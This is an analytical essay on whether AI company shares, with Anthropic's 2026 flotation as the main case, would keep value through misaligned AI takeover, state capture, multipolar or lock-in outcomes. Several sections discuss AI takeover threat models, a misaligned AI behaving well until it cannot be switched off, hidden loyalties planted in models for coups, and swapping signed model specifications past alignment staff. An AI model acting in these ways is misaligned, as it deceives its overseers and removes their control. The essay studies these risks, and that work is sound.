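# Which outcomes of the AI transition would leave AI shares both valuable and usable

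## What does an AI share entitle its holder to, and what must hold for it to survive the transition?

AI equity means shares, or options on shares, in companies that build advanced AI or supply its chips and data centres. Some holders intend to give the proceeds away, and some of those intend to wait until during or after the transition, the period in which they expect AI to go from assisting human work to outperforming people at nearly all of it. Each of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owns about 240 million of its shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026, the seven pledges are together worth about $112 billion.

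Such a plan can fail because the shares end up worth little, or because they are worth a great deal but the holder cannot spend the money on anything that matters. These two problems may be linked, with shares paying best in exactly the futures where altruists have the least left to fund.

### A claim, a vote and a right to sell

A share is a bundle of legal rights in a company. The main one is a claim on profits, in proportion to the holding, after the company has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes. The directors either pay these profits out as dividends or keep them in the business. Most shares also carry a vote, chiefly on who sits on the board. The holder can also sell the share, which is how people usually turn a stake in a fast-growing company into money, since such companies seldom pay dividends.

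A shareholder's rights exist only through the people who administer them. A registry records who owns what, company officers pay dividends and count votes according to that record, and courts compel the officers if they refuse. Unlike a gold bar in a hidden vault, a share would not survive the collapse of company law.

Anthropic's initial public offering shows how far the rights bundled in a share can be separated. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The banks handling the sale used an option to buy another 147 million, and when the sale closed two days later Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion. (Press reports of $81 billion count only the original 980 million shares.) Seven firms, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought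 a further $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. The shares closed just above $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 on their second (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

What the buyers got depends on the class of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders, other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, split among all Class A shares |
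| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees | None | Votes on certain protections only |

The trust has up to five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. The founders' share keeps its 50.1% however much stock they give away or the company issues. It lapses only once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and that together with the employees they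 can overrule the trust. According to the prospectus, public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The exception is when a majority of the founders cannot agree, in which case their share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

Anthropic's shares carry a full formal claim on profits, but the claim is weaker than usual. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. At the opening bell, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long over training and deployment as safety requires, and said that the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure" (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus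 warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). An altruist may well approve, but this is a promise to forgo profit in some circumstances, which are most likely to arise in the middle of the transition.

The missing vote matters little in ordinary times. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a class of stock with no votes, and Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that it trades at only a slight discount. But that discount reflects a period when courts worked and the people in control wanted the share price to rise. A holder who keeps the shares through the transition is relying on both conditions to continue, and cannot replace the directors if they don't.

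### Why hold one at all

Many altruistic holders of AI equity received it as part of their pay while working at AI companies, rather than choosing it as an investment. Others hold it because they expect it to grow faster than anything else they could own.

A subtler reason to own AI shares is mission hedging, which means investing so that a donor has more money in scenarios where the donor's cause needs it more. The standard example is a climate foundation that buys oil shares. If the world burns more oil than expected, the shares rise and the foundation has more to spend just as its work becomes more urgent. If oil use falls, the foundation loses money, but it also needs less. Similarly, someone worried about AI might own AI companies because they should do well if AI advances quickly, when there is also less time to make it safe. Economists have modelled the idea formally, but it depends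 on two conditions that may not hold. First, the share price has to rise as the problem gets worse, and a scandal over dangerous AI could easily sink the price just as the danger became plain. Second, the marginal value of money, meaning the good done by one more unit of spending given what others already spend, has to rise too. It might fall instead if a bigger industry is harder to influence or if frightened governments spend heavily on the problem. Mission hedging also can't help in the case of human extinction, since nobody would be left to use the money.

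### Five conditions

For a share to do any good on the far side of the transition, all of the following have to be true:

1. The company captures part of the gains from AI.
2. The holder keeps a meaningful fraction of the company as it issues new shares.
3. Whoever is in power honours the holder's title.
4. The holder can sell the share, or draw income from it, and spend the proceeds freely.
5. Something worth buying is for sale.

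A share is *valuable* here if it entitles its holder to a sizeable part of the world's wealth after the transition. For that, the company must capture gains from the transition and the holder must avoid dilution. A share is *usable* if the holder can turn it into money and spend the money as they choose. This requires that their ownership is honoured, that they are free to sell and spend, and that the market offers something worth buying.

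Suppose a founder owns 1% of a company that comes to own a tenth of everything. On paper, that stake is a thousandth of the world's wealth. If the government lets shareholders sell only to the state, and spend the proceeds only on their own households, the stake is valuable but an altruist can do almost nothing with it. Now suppose another holder's company lost the race to a cheaper rival, while the stock exchange and the courts kept working. That holder can sell freely and send the proceeds to any charity in the world, but the shares are worth very little.

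When value is measured as a fraction of world wealth, a holding can lose value even as it gains in dollars. If it grows a hundredfold while all wealth grows a thousandfold, its owner is far richer in dollars, but their fraction of world wealth falls to a tenth of what it was. Dollars may matter more to someone who wants to buy medicine, but the fraction is a better guide for someone bidding against other owners for land, energy or influence over the future.

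**Capturing the gains.** A technology can transform the economy without enriching the firms that make it or their shareholders. Rivals with similar models can compete prices down until most of the benefit goes to customers, and suppliers may take what is left. Anthropic is capturing large gains in revenue, which Oreskovic reported rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. But Zinner counts roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Most of the seven firms in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they stand to earn from its spending whether or not its shareholders do well.

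As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic is staking its business on "closing the loop" (using AI systems to improve AI systems) and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the plan works, it could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. On this reading, Anthropic would make large profits by the same route that leads into the most dangerous part of the transition.

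**Dilution.** When a company issues new shares, each old share becomes a smaller slice of it. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion shares in November, close to 8% of the roughly 18 billion implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share. Someone who held exactly 1% beforehand would have had about 0.92% afterwards. That is no loss in itself, since the company received $83 in cash for every new share, and a smaller slice of a richer company can be worth just as much. Holders lose when the company issues new shares for less than they are worth, whether to insiders, a government or a lender in a crisis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that before the flotation the board could, by a simple majority, issue stock the charter had already authorised, though some kinds of issue triggered protections unless a director elected by the preferred investors had approved them.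 The new structure protects the founders' voting power from dilution, but it doesn't protect anyone's claim on profits.

**Title.** Porcaro describes how shareholders might keep all their shares but lose most of what the shares represent. The US government may take private property, including corporate stock, if it pays "just compensation". To take control of a company with one class of stock, it would have to pay for at least half of that stock. At Anthropic, control sits in two shares, the founders' and the trust's, that have no claim on profits. A government could take only those two and argue that it owed far less than the company's full value, which was then $1.4 trillion based on the target for its flotation. Other shareholders would keep their claim on profits, but the new controllers would decide whether there were any. Porcaro thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and that a court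 might be sceptical of it. Engineers could also leave. Even so, the case shows that for title to be honoured, shareholders must keep more than their names in a registry.

**Selling and spending.** A Nasdaq listing lets Class A holders sell on a public market, whereas shareholders in private companies often need the company's consent to sell. Contracts can still limit early sales by insiders, and in a crisis a government could close the exchange or restrict payments abroad.

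**Something to buy.** OpenAI raised this condition with its investors years before Anthropic's flotation. It told them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at about the human level across the board). NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported the warning while SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so it evidently didn't deter investors. OpenAI's terms in that period also capped what investors could earn. An interview on 80,000 Hours, a career advice site for altruists, put Microsoft's cap at 100 times its investment. OpenAI has since replaced the capped terms with ordinary stock.

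The warning can be read in two ways, and the difference matters to a donor. Money might lose its role because AI makes everything people want nearly free, in which case charities would no longer need to buy much of what they buy now. Or it might lose its role because those in control distribute resources by some other rule, in which case the needs would remain but the donor's wealth could not help meet them.

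### What Anthropic tells buyers

About 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that such systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", through misalignment or self-preserving behaviour. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports other admissions from the filing. Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophe, and AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries.

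Anthropic's filing warns of government action, which the company has already faced. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and courts have since ruled both for and against the company. The filing warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights a further warning, of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to the company's stance on safety. It is less clear how directly the filing addresses outright seizure. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among its political risks, whereas Porcaro suggests that it may not mention the government taking control.

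A buyer can infer little about a risk's probability from its presence in a prospectus, because lawyers include risk factors partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. Mowshowitz, however, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Amodei's personal estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, is more informative than either the warning or its brevity.

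The billions that investors paid don't show that they disbelieve him either. Someone who fears extinction gains nothing by moving from shares into cash, because extinction would make the cash worthless too. A share price therefore mostly reflects the outcomes in which someone survives to collect.

### Four ways it could turn out

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans. Registries and courts would then operate only as long as those systems allowed, and a shareholder's title would depend on the goals of systems that had never agreed to honour it.

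State capture puts people in that position. A government, or a small group acting through a state or a company, gains control of advanced AI and uses it to rule. Porcaro's seizure of two shares would be a mild, legal first step. The new rulers might cancel private holdings, leave them alone because their supporters hold some, or honour them on condition that holders don't use the money to fund opposition.

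In a multipolar outcome, many AI systems, firms and states coexist and none controls the rest. This outcome looks most like the present and is the one long-term holders of AI equity tend to have in mind. Legal title to shares is probably safest here, and the doubts are more about competition, dilution and tax.

Value lock-in means fixing institutions, goals or ownership so firmly that later generations cannot change them. An early settlement that made existing property rights permanent would make shares more secure than they have ever been, but shares would be void if the settlement instead divided the world's resources equally among the living, or by some rule nobody has yet thought of.

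The four outcomes can overlap. Takeover, capture and the multipolar outcome differ in who holds power, while lock-in concerns whether anything can change afterwards, so it can accompany any of them. A captured state can lock in its rulers' values, and many owners could bind themselves to a permanent settlement by treaty. The probabilities of the four therefore need not add up to 100%. The outcomes can also follow one another. For example, an owner might keep a share intact through ten multipolar years and lose title to it to a government in the eleventh.

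## Would shares mean anything after a takeover by misaligned AI?

Shares would probably not mean anything after such a takeover, because the AIs would control the registries and courts that make shares enforceable. The AIs could simply ignore the register of shareholders without cancelling anyone's shares.

Many informed people nonetheless talk as if AI shares will one day buy galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz examines one version of this view, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel on how wealth would accumulate once machines do all the work. He grants that the shrewdest investors end up owning galaxies on the essay's premises, but he points out that those premises include two strong assumptions, that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale.

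### The case against owning galaxies

The argument that shares would mean nothing is that an entry in a share register gives someone control over resources only because an owner, a state or some other body will use force to back it. Governments already override such entries when it suits them. An AI far more capable than any human institution would displace whoever now enforces them. Shareholders would then be unable to defend their claims, just as the Aztecs could not defend their gold against the better-armed Spanish.

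A misaligned AI also has no obvious reason to hand resources to humans, follow their instructions and perhaps accept replacement by a newer model when it could use everything within reach for its own ends. Even an AI that wanted to obey the law might not leave owners with their holdings, since an AI vastly cleverer than the owners could get them to sign those holdings away in valid contracts.

A world of many AIs looks more hopeful for human shareholders, because the AIs might need rules among themselves. States keep treaties partly because war would be worse for them, and AIs could respect one another's property for the same reason. But treaties protect only the states that join them. AIs could enforce property rights among themselves as strictly as we do and still exclude humans, just as our land law ignores animals' territories.

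If misaligned AIs had taken over, they could almost by definition ignore people's property titles. The argument that they would do so is much less secure, because it depends on what they want and what they would lose by taking the property.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes a narrower objection. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he asks why anyone treats property rights assigned by human legal systems like inviolable laws of physics. He compares this to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. On his argument, anyone who expects to keep their property must explain why the AIs would care about their claim to it. Jan Kulveit, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, says people first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable and, when they give up that belief, that their AI stock will be.

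### Extinction, an allotment, or trade

"Misaligned" covers futures that differ enormously for the people in them, and somewhat for their shares.

If everyone dies, a share is worth nothing. Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a large fraction of people to die but thinks literal extinction is unlikely, though he stresses how speculative the subject is. Levin, in *John Clark Levin’s Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He reasons that humans would fight back, so they would die off as a side effect of explosive industrial growth only if the AIs had disempowered them almost instantly.

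Even if humanity survived a takeover, its AI shares would still mean nothing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs keep nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach and leave humanity a sliver. The AIs in this scenario care about people slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Even slight concern could let people live very well on that sliver, since the AIs would lose nothing by sharing technical knowledge and only matter would be scarce. In the comments, one reader doubts that humans would get even this much, arguing that leaving the Earth its sunlight might be as small a sacrifice for a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who would like them. Another replies that people do spend something on endangered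 species, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources would keep humanity alive.

Whoever is right, humanity would receive the allotment because the AIs chose to grant it, and they would have no reason to divide it according to who owned shares. If the humans living on it kept honouring company law among themselves, a share in a hotel might keep some value, but a share in an AI company would be a claim on a firm that no longer controlled its models and had lost its data centres to the AIs.

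Shares would work roughly as they do now only in the third case, where the AIs have their own, possibly strange, aims but pursue them by earning, buying and investing under existing law. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on them. A human shareholder could still collect dividends and sell shares. This may not be a takeover at all, or it may be one in which the AIs hold power and keep the law because it suits them. If it is, shareholders keep their title only as long as keeping the law suits the AIs.

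### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

One answer is to give the AIs legal rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units of whatever it values. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this prisoner's dilemma, because AI companies own their AIs and may delete or retrain any that turn out to have the wrong goals.

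Humans and AIs can't avoid a conflict by signing a contract not to fight, because if the AIs broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it. A shareholder's claim to a sizeable part of the world's wealth has a similar weakness. Courts can enforce it only while nobody able to overthrow them would gain by doing so, and the gain from overthrowing them grows with the size of the claims they protect.

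Salib and Goldstein propose small bargains instead. Under their scheme, AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then do another job for more computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 units to the AI, more than its one-off gain from attacking.

That sum gives a distant trade the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Meeting that threshold takes little patience if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but a great deal if they trade only a few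 times a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but peace in this model depends on a large and continuing volume of worthwhile trade. Even with that much trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so a side that expects an attack still has reason to strike.

The trade has to include human labour. AIs might at first buy land, chips and power stations from people, but once AIs owned these, humans would need something else to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why AIs might still buy human labour. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in billable time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

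But this works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also acknowledge that their scheme fails if human labour stops being worth buying. A shareholder who relies on the scheme is betting that human work will stay valuable, which is odd when their shares are a bet on AI outperforming people at nearly all of it.

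### Precedent as a reason

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi imagines a future in which AIs do all the work and people live entirely on dividends and rent. The AIs would also own property, and he argues that they would leave human property alone because taking it would make their own less secure.

He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's non-federal wealth, about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop investing. He also cites Soviet Russia's seizure of industry and grain between 1918 and 1921. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

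The Russian example is weaker than it looks because the country was also fighting a civil war, and the state was taking from the workers and farmers who produced the goods. Robbing producers discourages production, but Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why AIs would worry about a precedent that applied only to people who produce nothing.

Assadi replied that AIs would refrain from robbing humans because they expect to become useless themselves. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The oldest still works today but can see that newer models will replace it, leaving it with property and no job, like the humans. It therefore has good reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing those who don't work. Even a generation that never expected to fall behind might not rob humans if doing so would lead all the other AIs to strike or demand higher wages.

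Filan doubted that a strike would deter the strongest AIs, since they could seize the strikers' computers and run copies of themselves instead. Human conquerors have never been able to replace a territory's workers so quickly. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the hardware first, and that an economy would probably still need small, cheap models for simple jobs. They agreed that it was unclear how easily one AI could destroy computers that another wanted.

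Dwarkesh Patel and Trammell assumed in their essay that property would survive, and Patel has argued elsewhere for making sure that it does. For equity to mean anything after the stock market has grown a thousandfold, he writes, AIs must be "bought into our legal and economic systems". He thinks humans start in a strong bargaining position, since they own the computers and the capital and can do physical work that the first advanced AIs will still find hard. An AI that set up on its own in the desert would fall behind AIs that leased human factories and obeyed human law. Later, humans would be like pensioners supported by workers. American workers on six-figure incomes give up roughly a fifth of their pay to the old, he says, mostly because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating.

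The three accounts therefore differ on what AIs will want from people. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AIs to keep buying human labour. Patel's requires human labour and capital to matter at the start, for long enough that AIs build their affairs around human institutions. Assadi's central argument requires neither condition, though he does want AIs to develop within the human legal system. His account is the only one that protects shareholders who do no work in a fully automated economy, and it relies the most on AIs' fear of precedent.

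Patel's pensioners also have votes, which humans might lack. A reader commenting on his essay says that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, and gives the European aristocracy as a comparison. Governments depend on whoever does the work and pays the taxes. If AIs do both, they may eventually ask why they are supporting anybody else.

### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

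Much of the interview with Assadi is about whether AIs might abandon human property law if they became much better at cooperating. Assadi thinks humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean pipes. Humans can understand offers, so he expects AIs to deal with us at whatever level we can manage. Amazon doesn't take a beach ice cream seller's stall, even though he doesn't understand how Amazon organises itself.

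But Amazon and the ice cream seller live under a government that could punish either of them. After a takeover, no government would have that power over the AIs. Filan argued that language gave humans a way of cooperating that other animals lack, and that it would be a strange coincidence if no further leap of that size were possible. AIs might, for example, run accurate simulations of one another before making a deal. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that AIs might merge, or jointly build a single successor to pursue all their goals, and then have no use for property rights.

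Assadi replies that the leap may never come, or that humans may be able to upgrade themselves enough to take part. He adds that if only some AIs make the leap, those left behind will have the same reason as before to defend humans, and those that make it may fear being left behind by the next one. This last reply fails for AIs that believe there won't be another leap, which would be the most powerful of all, and his only remaining answer to them is the threat of a strike.

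The history he cites to argue that conquerors seldom take everything has a related weakness. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, some Indian princes kept their estates until after British rule ended, and the Mongols dropped a plan to turn northern China into pasture when an adviser persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. In Mexico and China, at least, the conquerors needed the people they had conquered, either to help govern or to pay taxes. This supports Salib and Goldstein, who think humans are safe while they are useful, but it is much less reassuring for Assadi's rentiers.

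Assadi acknowledges that Tasmania is the case that fits his argument worst. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population gradually lost many technologies. When British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century, they found no central authority to bargain with. They killed many of the Tasmanians, moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, and took the land. Assadi calls the Tasmanians "pretty much extinct", but their living descendants reject that description. He says the gap in capability was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a legal system, whereas AIs would develop within ours.

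His case therefore depends on gradual growth, as he acknowledges. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5% to 10%, partly because the supply of chips would be fixed while it happened and AIs would have to generate all their own training data. If one AI quickly pulled far ahead of everyone else and could supply all its own needs, property rights would not restrain it. This is the main reason he still puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% even if the world adopts his proposal, and perhaps twice that if it doesn't.

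Those numbers are low for this debate, and some of the evidence behind them is out of date. Assadi last revised his essay in January 2026, and he relied on the fact that AI couldn't yet fully replace junior programmers and struggled to book flights. Anthropic has since told investors that Claude writes a growing share of its code. The company also plans to use AI to improve AI, which is the kind of feedback Assadi thinks will probably fizzle out. Assadi also works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs.

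### Taking part of it

Fear of setting a precedent may stop AIs from taking everything but still let them take most of it. Assadi's example of a more rational policy towards Native Americans is Thomas Jefferson's plan for tribes such as the Cherokee to adopt modern farming. Assadi says they would then have needed perhaps a tenth of their land and could have handed over the rest in a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson's government later broke its treaties and expelled them. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises. Filan observed that Jefferson's plan was still expropriation, and Assadi agreed that it was economically rational, though not that it was just.

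Salib and Goldstein's figures allow a rough estimate of what humans might keep. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both would gain from a peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AIs were instead 99% likely to win, they could expect 79.2% from war and humans only 0.8%. Both sides could still gain from peace, but a deal would leave humans with between 0.8% and 20.8%. If the AIs could win without destroying much, the upper limit would be lower.

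AIs seizing human property would probably start with shares. Seizing homes or food would provoke desperate resistance, whereas relatively few people own most of the shares in AI companies. Those shares are also easy to dilute or tax, and they are claims on the things AIs most want. The AIs could call the seizure a correction, as governments often have, and tell each other that it set no precedent.

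Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of attempting some expropriation, and that once one tried, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi replied that the other AIs might police the offender to protect the system, as the United States should have done with settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

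Mowshowitz expects the danger to grow with time. He argues that AIs that can own property will invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital, and that if humans don't lose their wealth quickly enough, the AIs may agree to take it while respecting one another's. Groups with money and little power have often had their wealth taken. Salib and Goldstein give the example, in a footnote, of the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out the wealthiest Jewish merchants and confiscated the assets of its victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones. Assadi thinks this kind of damage would deter expropriation, but it didn't deter the Inquisition.

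### What the shares would be worth if it worked

If AIs get property rights and respect ours, holders of AI equity would face a problem that owners of farmland would not. Filan asked what would be left for humans to own, and Assadi answered that they could own basically anything except the AIs themselves, so they could still own the companies that make AIs. But those companies earn their money from work that AIs do for nothing, and an AI that owns its labour can ask to be paid for it.

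When Filan interviewed Salib for AXRP's *44* (2025), they discussed whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights. Filan suggested that such rights might be a disguised pause on AI development, since nobody would pay to train an AI that could then keep its wages. Assadi has two answers. Companies could train AIs that want to hand over their pay, or the law could entitle the maker to part of what each AI earns. Filan objected to the first answer on the grounds that a company able to instil that wish could instil any other, and so would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that early AIs may be easy to align while their successors drift, and that the rights are meant for that later stage.

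Shareholders would lose something under either answer. Filan mentioned a possible 10% tax, a legal stake that would leave a developer with a tenth of the earnings it could take from AIs it owned outright. Companies that supply chips and data centres might do better, since free AIs would still need hardware to run on. Assadi also expects AIs to control most property eventually, whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. A human's holding could then shrink towards nothing as a share of world wealth, even with full legal protection.

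### Why the share price gives no warning

Share prices may not reflect any of this beforehand. The abilities that would let an AI take over are largely the ones that make it valuable to customers, so revenue and risk can rise together. A misaligned AI that understood its position would also have good reason to work well and behave itself while humans could still switch it off, so profits might be highest just before the takeover.

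Investors also can't easily correct the price, because a winning bet on a takeover, like one on extinction, would probably never pay out. Anthropic's valuation is therefore almost no evidence of whether the law will still be enforced. Shareholders who plan to sell when they see signs of alarm in the market may never see any.

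## Would shares survive if a government or a small group seized control of AI?

Shares could well survive, and they might be worth more than ever. Rulers who controlled the most advanced AI would want the company that makes it to keep running, and its profits could be enormous if they closed its rivals. The rulers could stay in charge without cancelling anyone's shares. But shareholders could collect dividends, sell their stock or give the proceeds away only as long as the rulers didn't object.

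In one respect, shareholders have better prospects under human rulers than under misaligned AIs. Human rulers grew up with property, usually own some, and owe their position partly to other property owners. How much that helps shareholders depends on how long the rulers need those owners' support.

### Why rulers would need owners less

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to take power. It starts from the fact that nobody seizes or keeps power alone. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers to follow his orders, and a president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials, police officers and judges to go along. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or change sides, and the attempt will fail if enough of them refuse. If AI can do these people's jobs, the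 plotters no longer need their consent.

The report describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company might replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally, even against the law. Someone might instead hide a loyalty inside systems that appear to serve everybody. An army, for example, could buy software that secretly obeyed an executive at the supplier. If those systems then helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few people at the leading company could seize control without tampering with any system, if an intelligence explosion gave them sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

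Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument about political power also applies to property. A government that seizes investors' assets today usually harms itself, because investment dries up, tax revenue falls and skilled people emigrate. Once AI systems run the factories and the state can fund itself from what they produce, all of these losses do it less harm. Investors can't punish a government by refusing to lend to it if it doesn't need to borrow.

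While a takeover was under way, its leaders would still need engineers, rich backers and chip suppliers, many of them in other countries, and might promise to respect property to keep their support. Keeping that promise could also cost the leaders little. If the economy grew a thousandfold, they could take 99% of it and the old owners would still be ten times richer with the remaining 1%. But the owners would have no way to enforce the promise once the rulers no longer needed their support.

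Rulers would also care more about some kinds of spending than others, and would have more reason to mind a billionaire buying newspapers than yachts. This is bad for altruists in particular, because many who hold AI equity want to influence who controls AI and what it is used for, and no regime that had seized AI would want private citizens to fund such efforts. Rulers might still be glad for altruists to pay for vaccines.

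### Could a few insiders redirect the AI?

Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies* led to a long argument over whether company insiders could do this. Lermen asks readers to imagine a chief executive who has aligned an AI to his own wishes, and whose board then points out that it has the legal right to remove him. Lermen thinks it absurd to expect him to step down.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the scenario AI 2027, answered that the chief executive would probably never get that far. AI companies train their models to follow specifications, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes its own. Alexander expects future specifications to keep requiring roughly what an employer would want from a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to some kind of corporate board. He thinks the government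 would join that board once it understood what was at stake. To add "obey the chief executive in everything", someone would have to get it past the alignment team (the staff who train models to behave as intended), the shareholders and the government. Alexander adds that the executive would be risking prison when he could safely become a trillionaire.

Alexander thinks there will be little time to change this arrangement after AI can work like a good employee and before it becomes superintelligent. Policymakers would ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely and get excellent advice. Today's institutions would then develop into future ones, and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because revolutions are hard to organise quickly.

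One critic replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing people loyal to him, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, probably has more control over key appointments at the company than Stalin had over Soviet ones. The critic argued that Altman would have to buy some people off, but far fewer than all the world's property owners, and that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling everything within reach.

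Alexander was unpersuaded, because Altman could not even stop his alignment teams from criticising him, quitting and founding competitors. To carry out the plot, Altman would have to dismiss the current team without arousing suspicion and replace it with people who were both servile and extremely able, since a mistake could destroy the world. The new team would then have to change every important model, probably over months, without anyone revealing the plot. Unlike Stalin, Altman could not have objectors killed. He would also need a lead so large that every other company and country together couldn't stop him.

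Other commenters suggested ways around these obstacles. One thought it less far-fetched that a whole company would align its AI to its own interests, at everyone else's expense, and lie about it in the published specification. Another suggested training the models to follow whichever document carried the company's digital signature. An executive who kept the signing key could then swap the document at the last moment, and each earlier step would look harmless to the staff who carried it out.

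Alexander's argument is most convincing while people do the work, since his conspirators fail mainly because colleagues notice and object. He mentions plots that wait until AIs do most of the alignment work, but says they require implausible assumptions about who has which permissions. These plots deserve more attention now, because Anthropic has told investors that Claude does more and more of its safety research, and each researcher replaced by AI leaves one fewer person who might refuse to help or tell others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties, which would partly make up for the missing colleagues. Shareholders are a weaker check than Alexander suggests, at least at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all the public shareholders.

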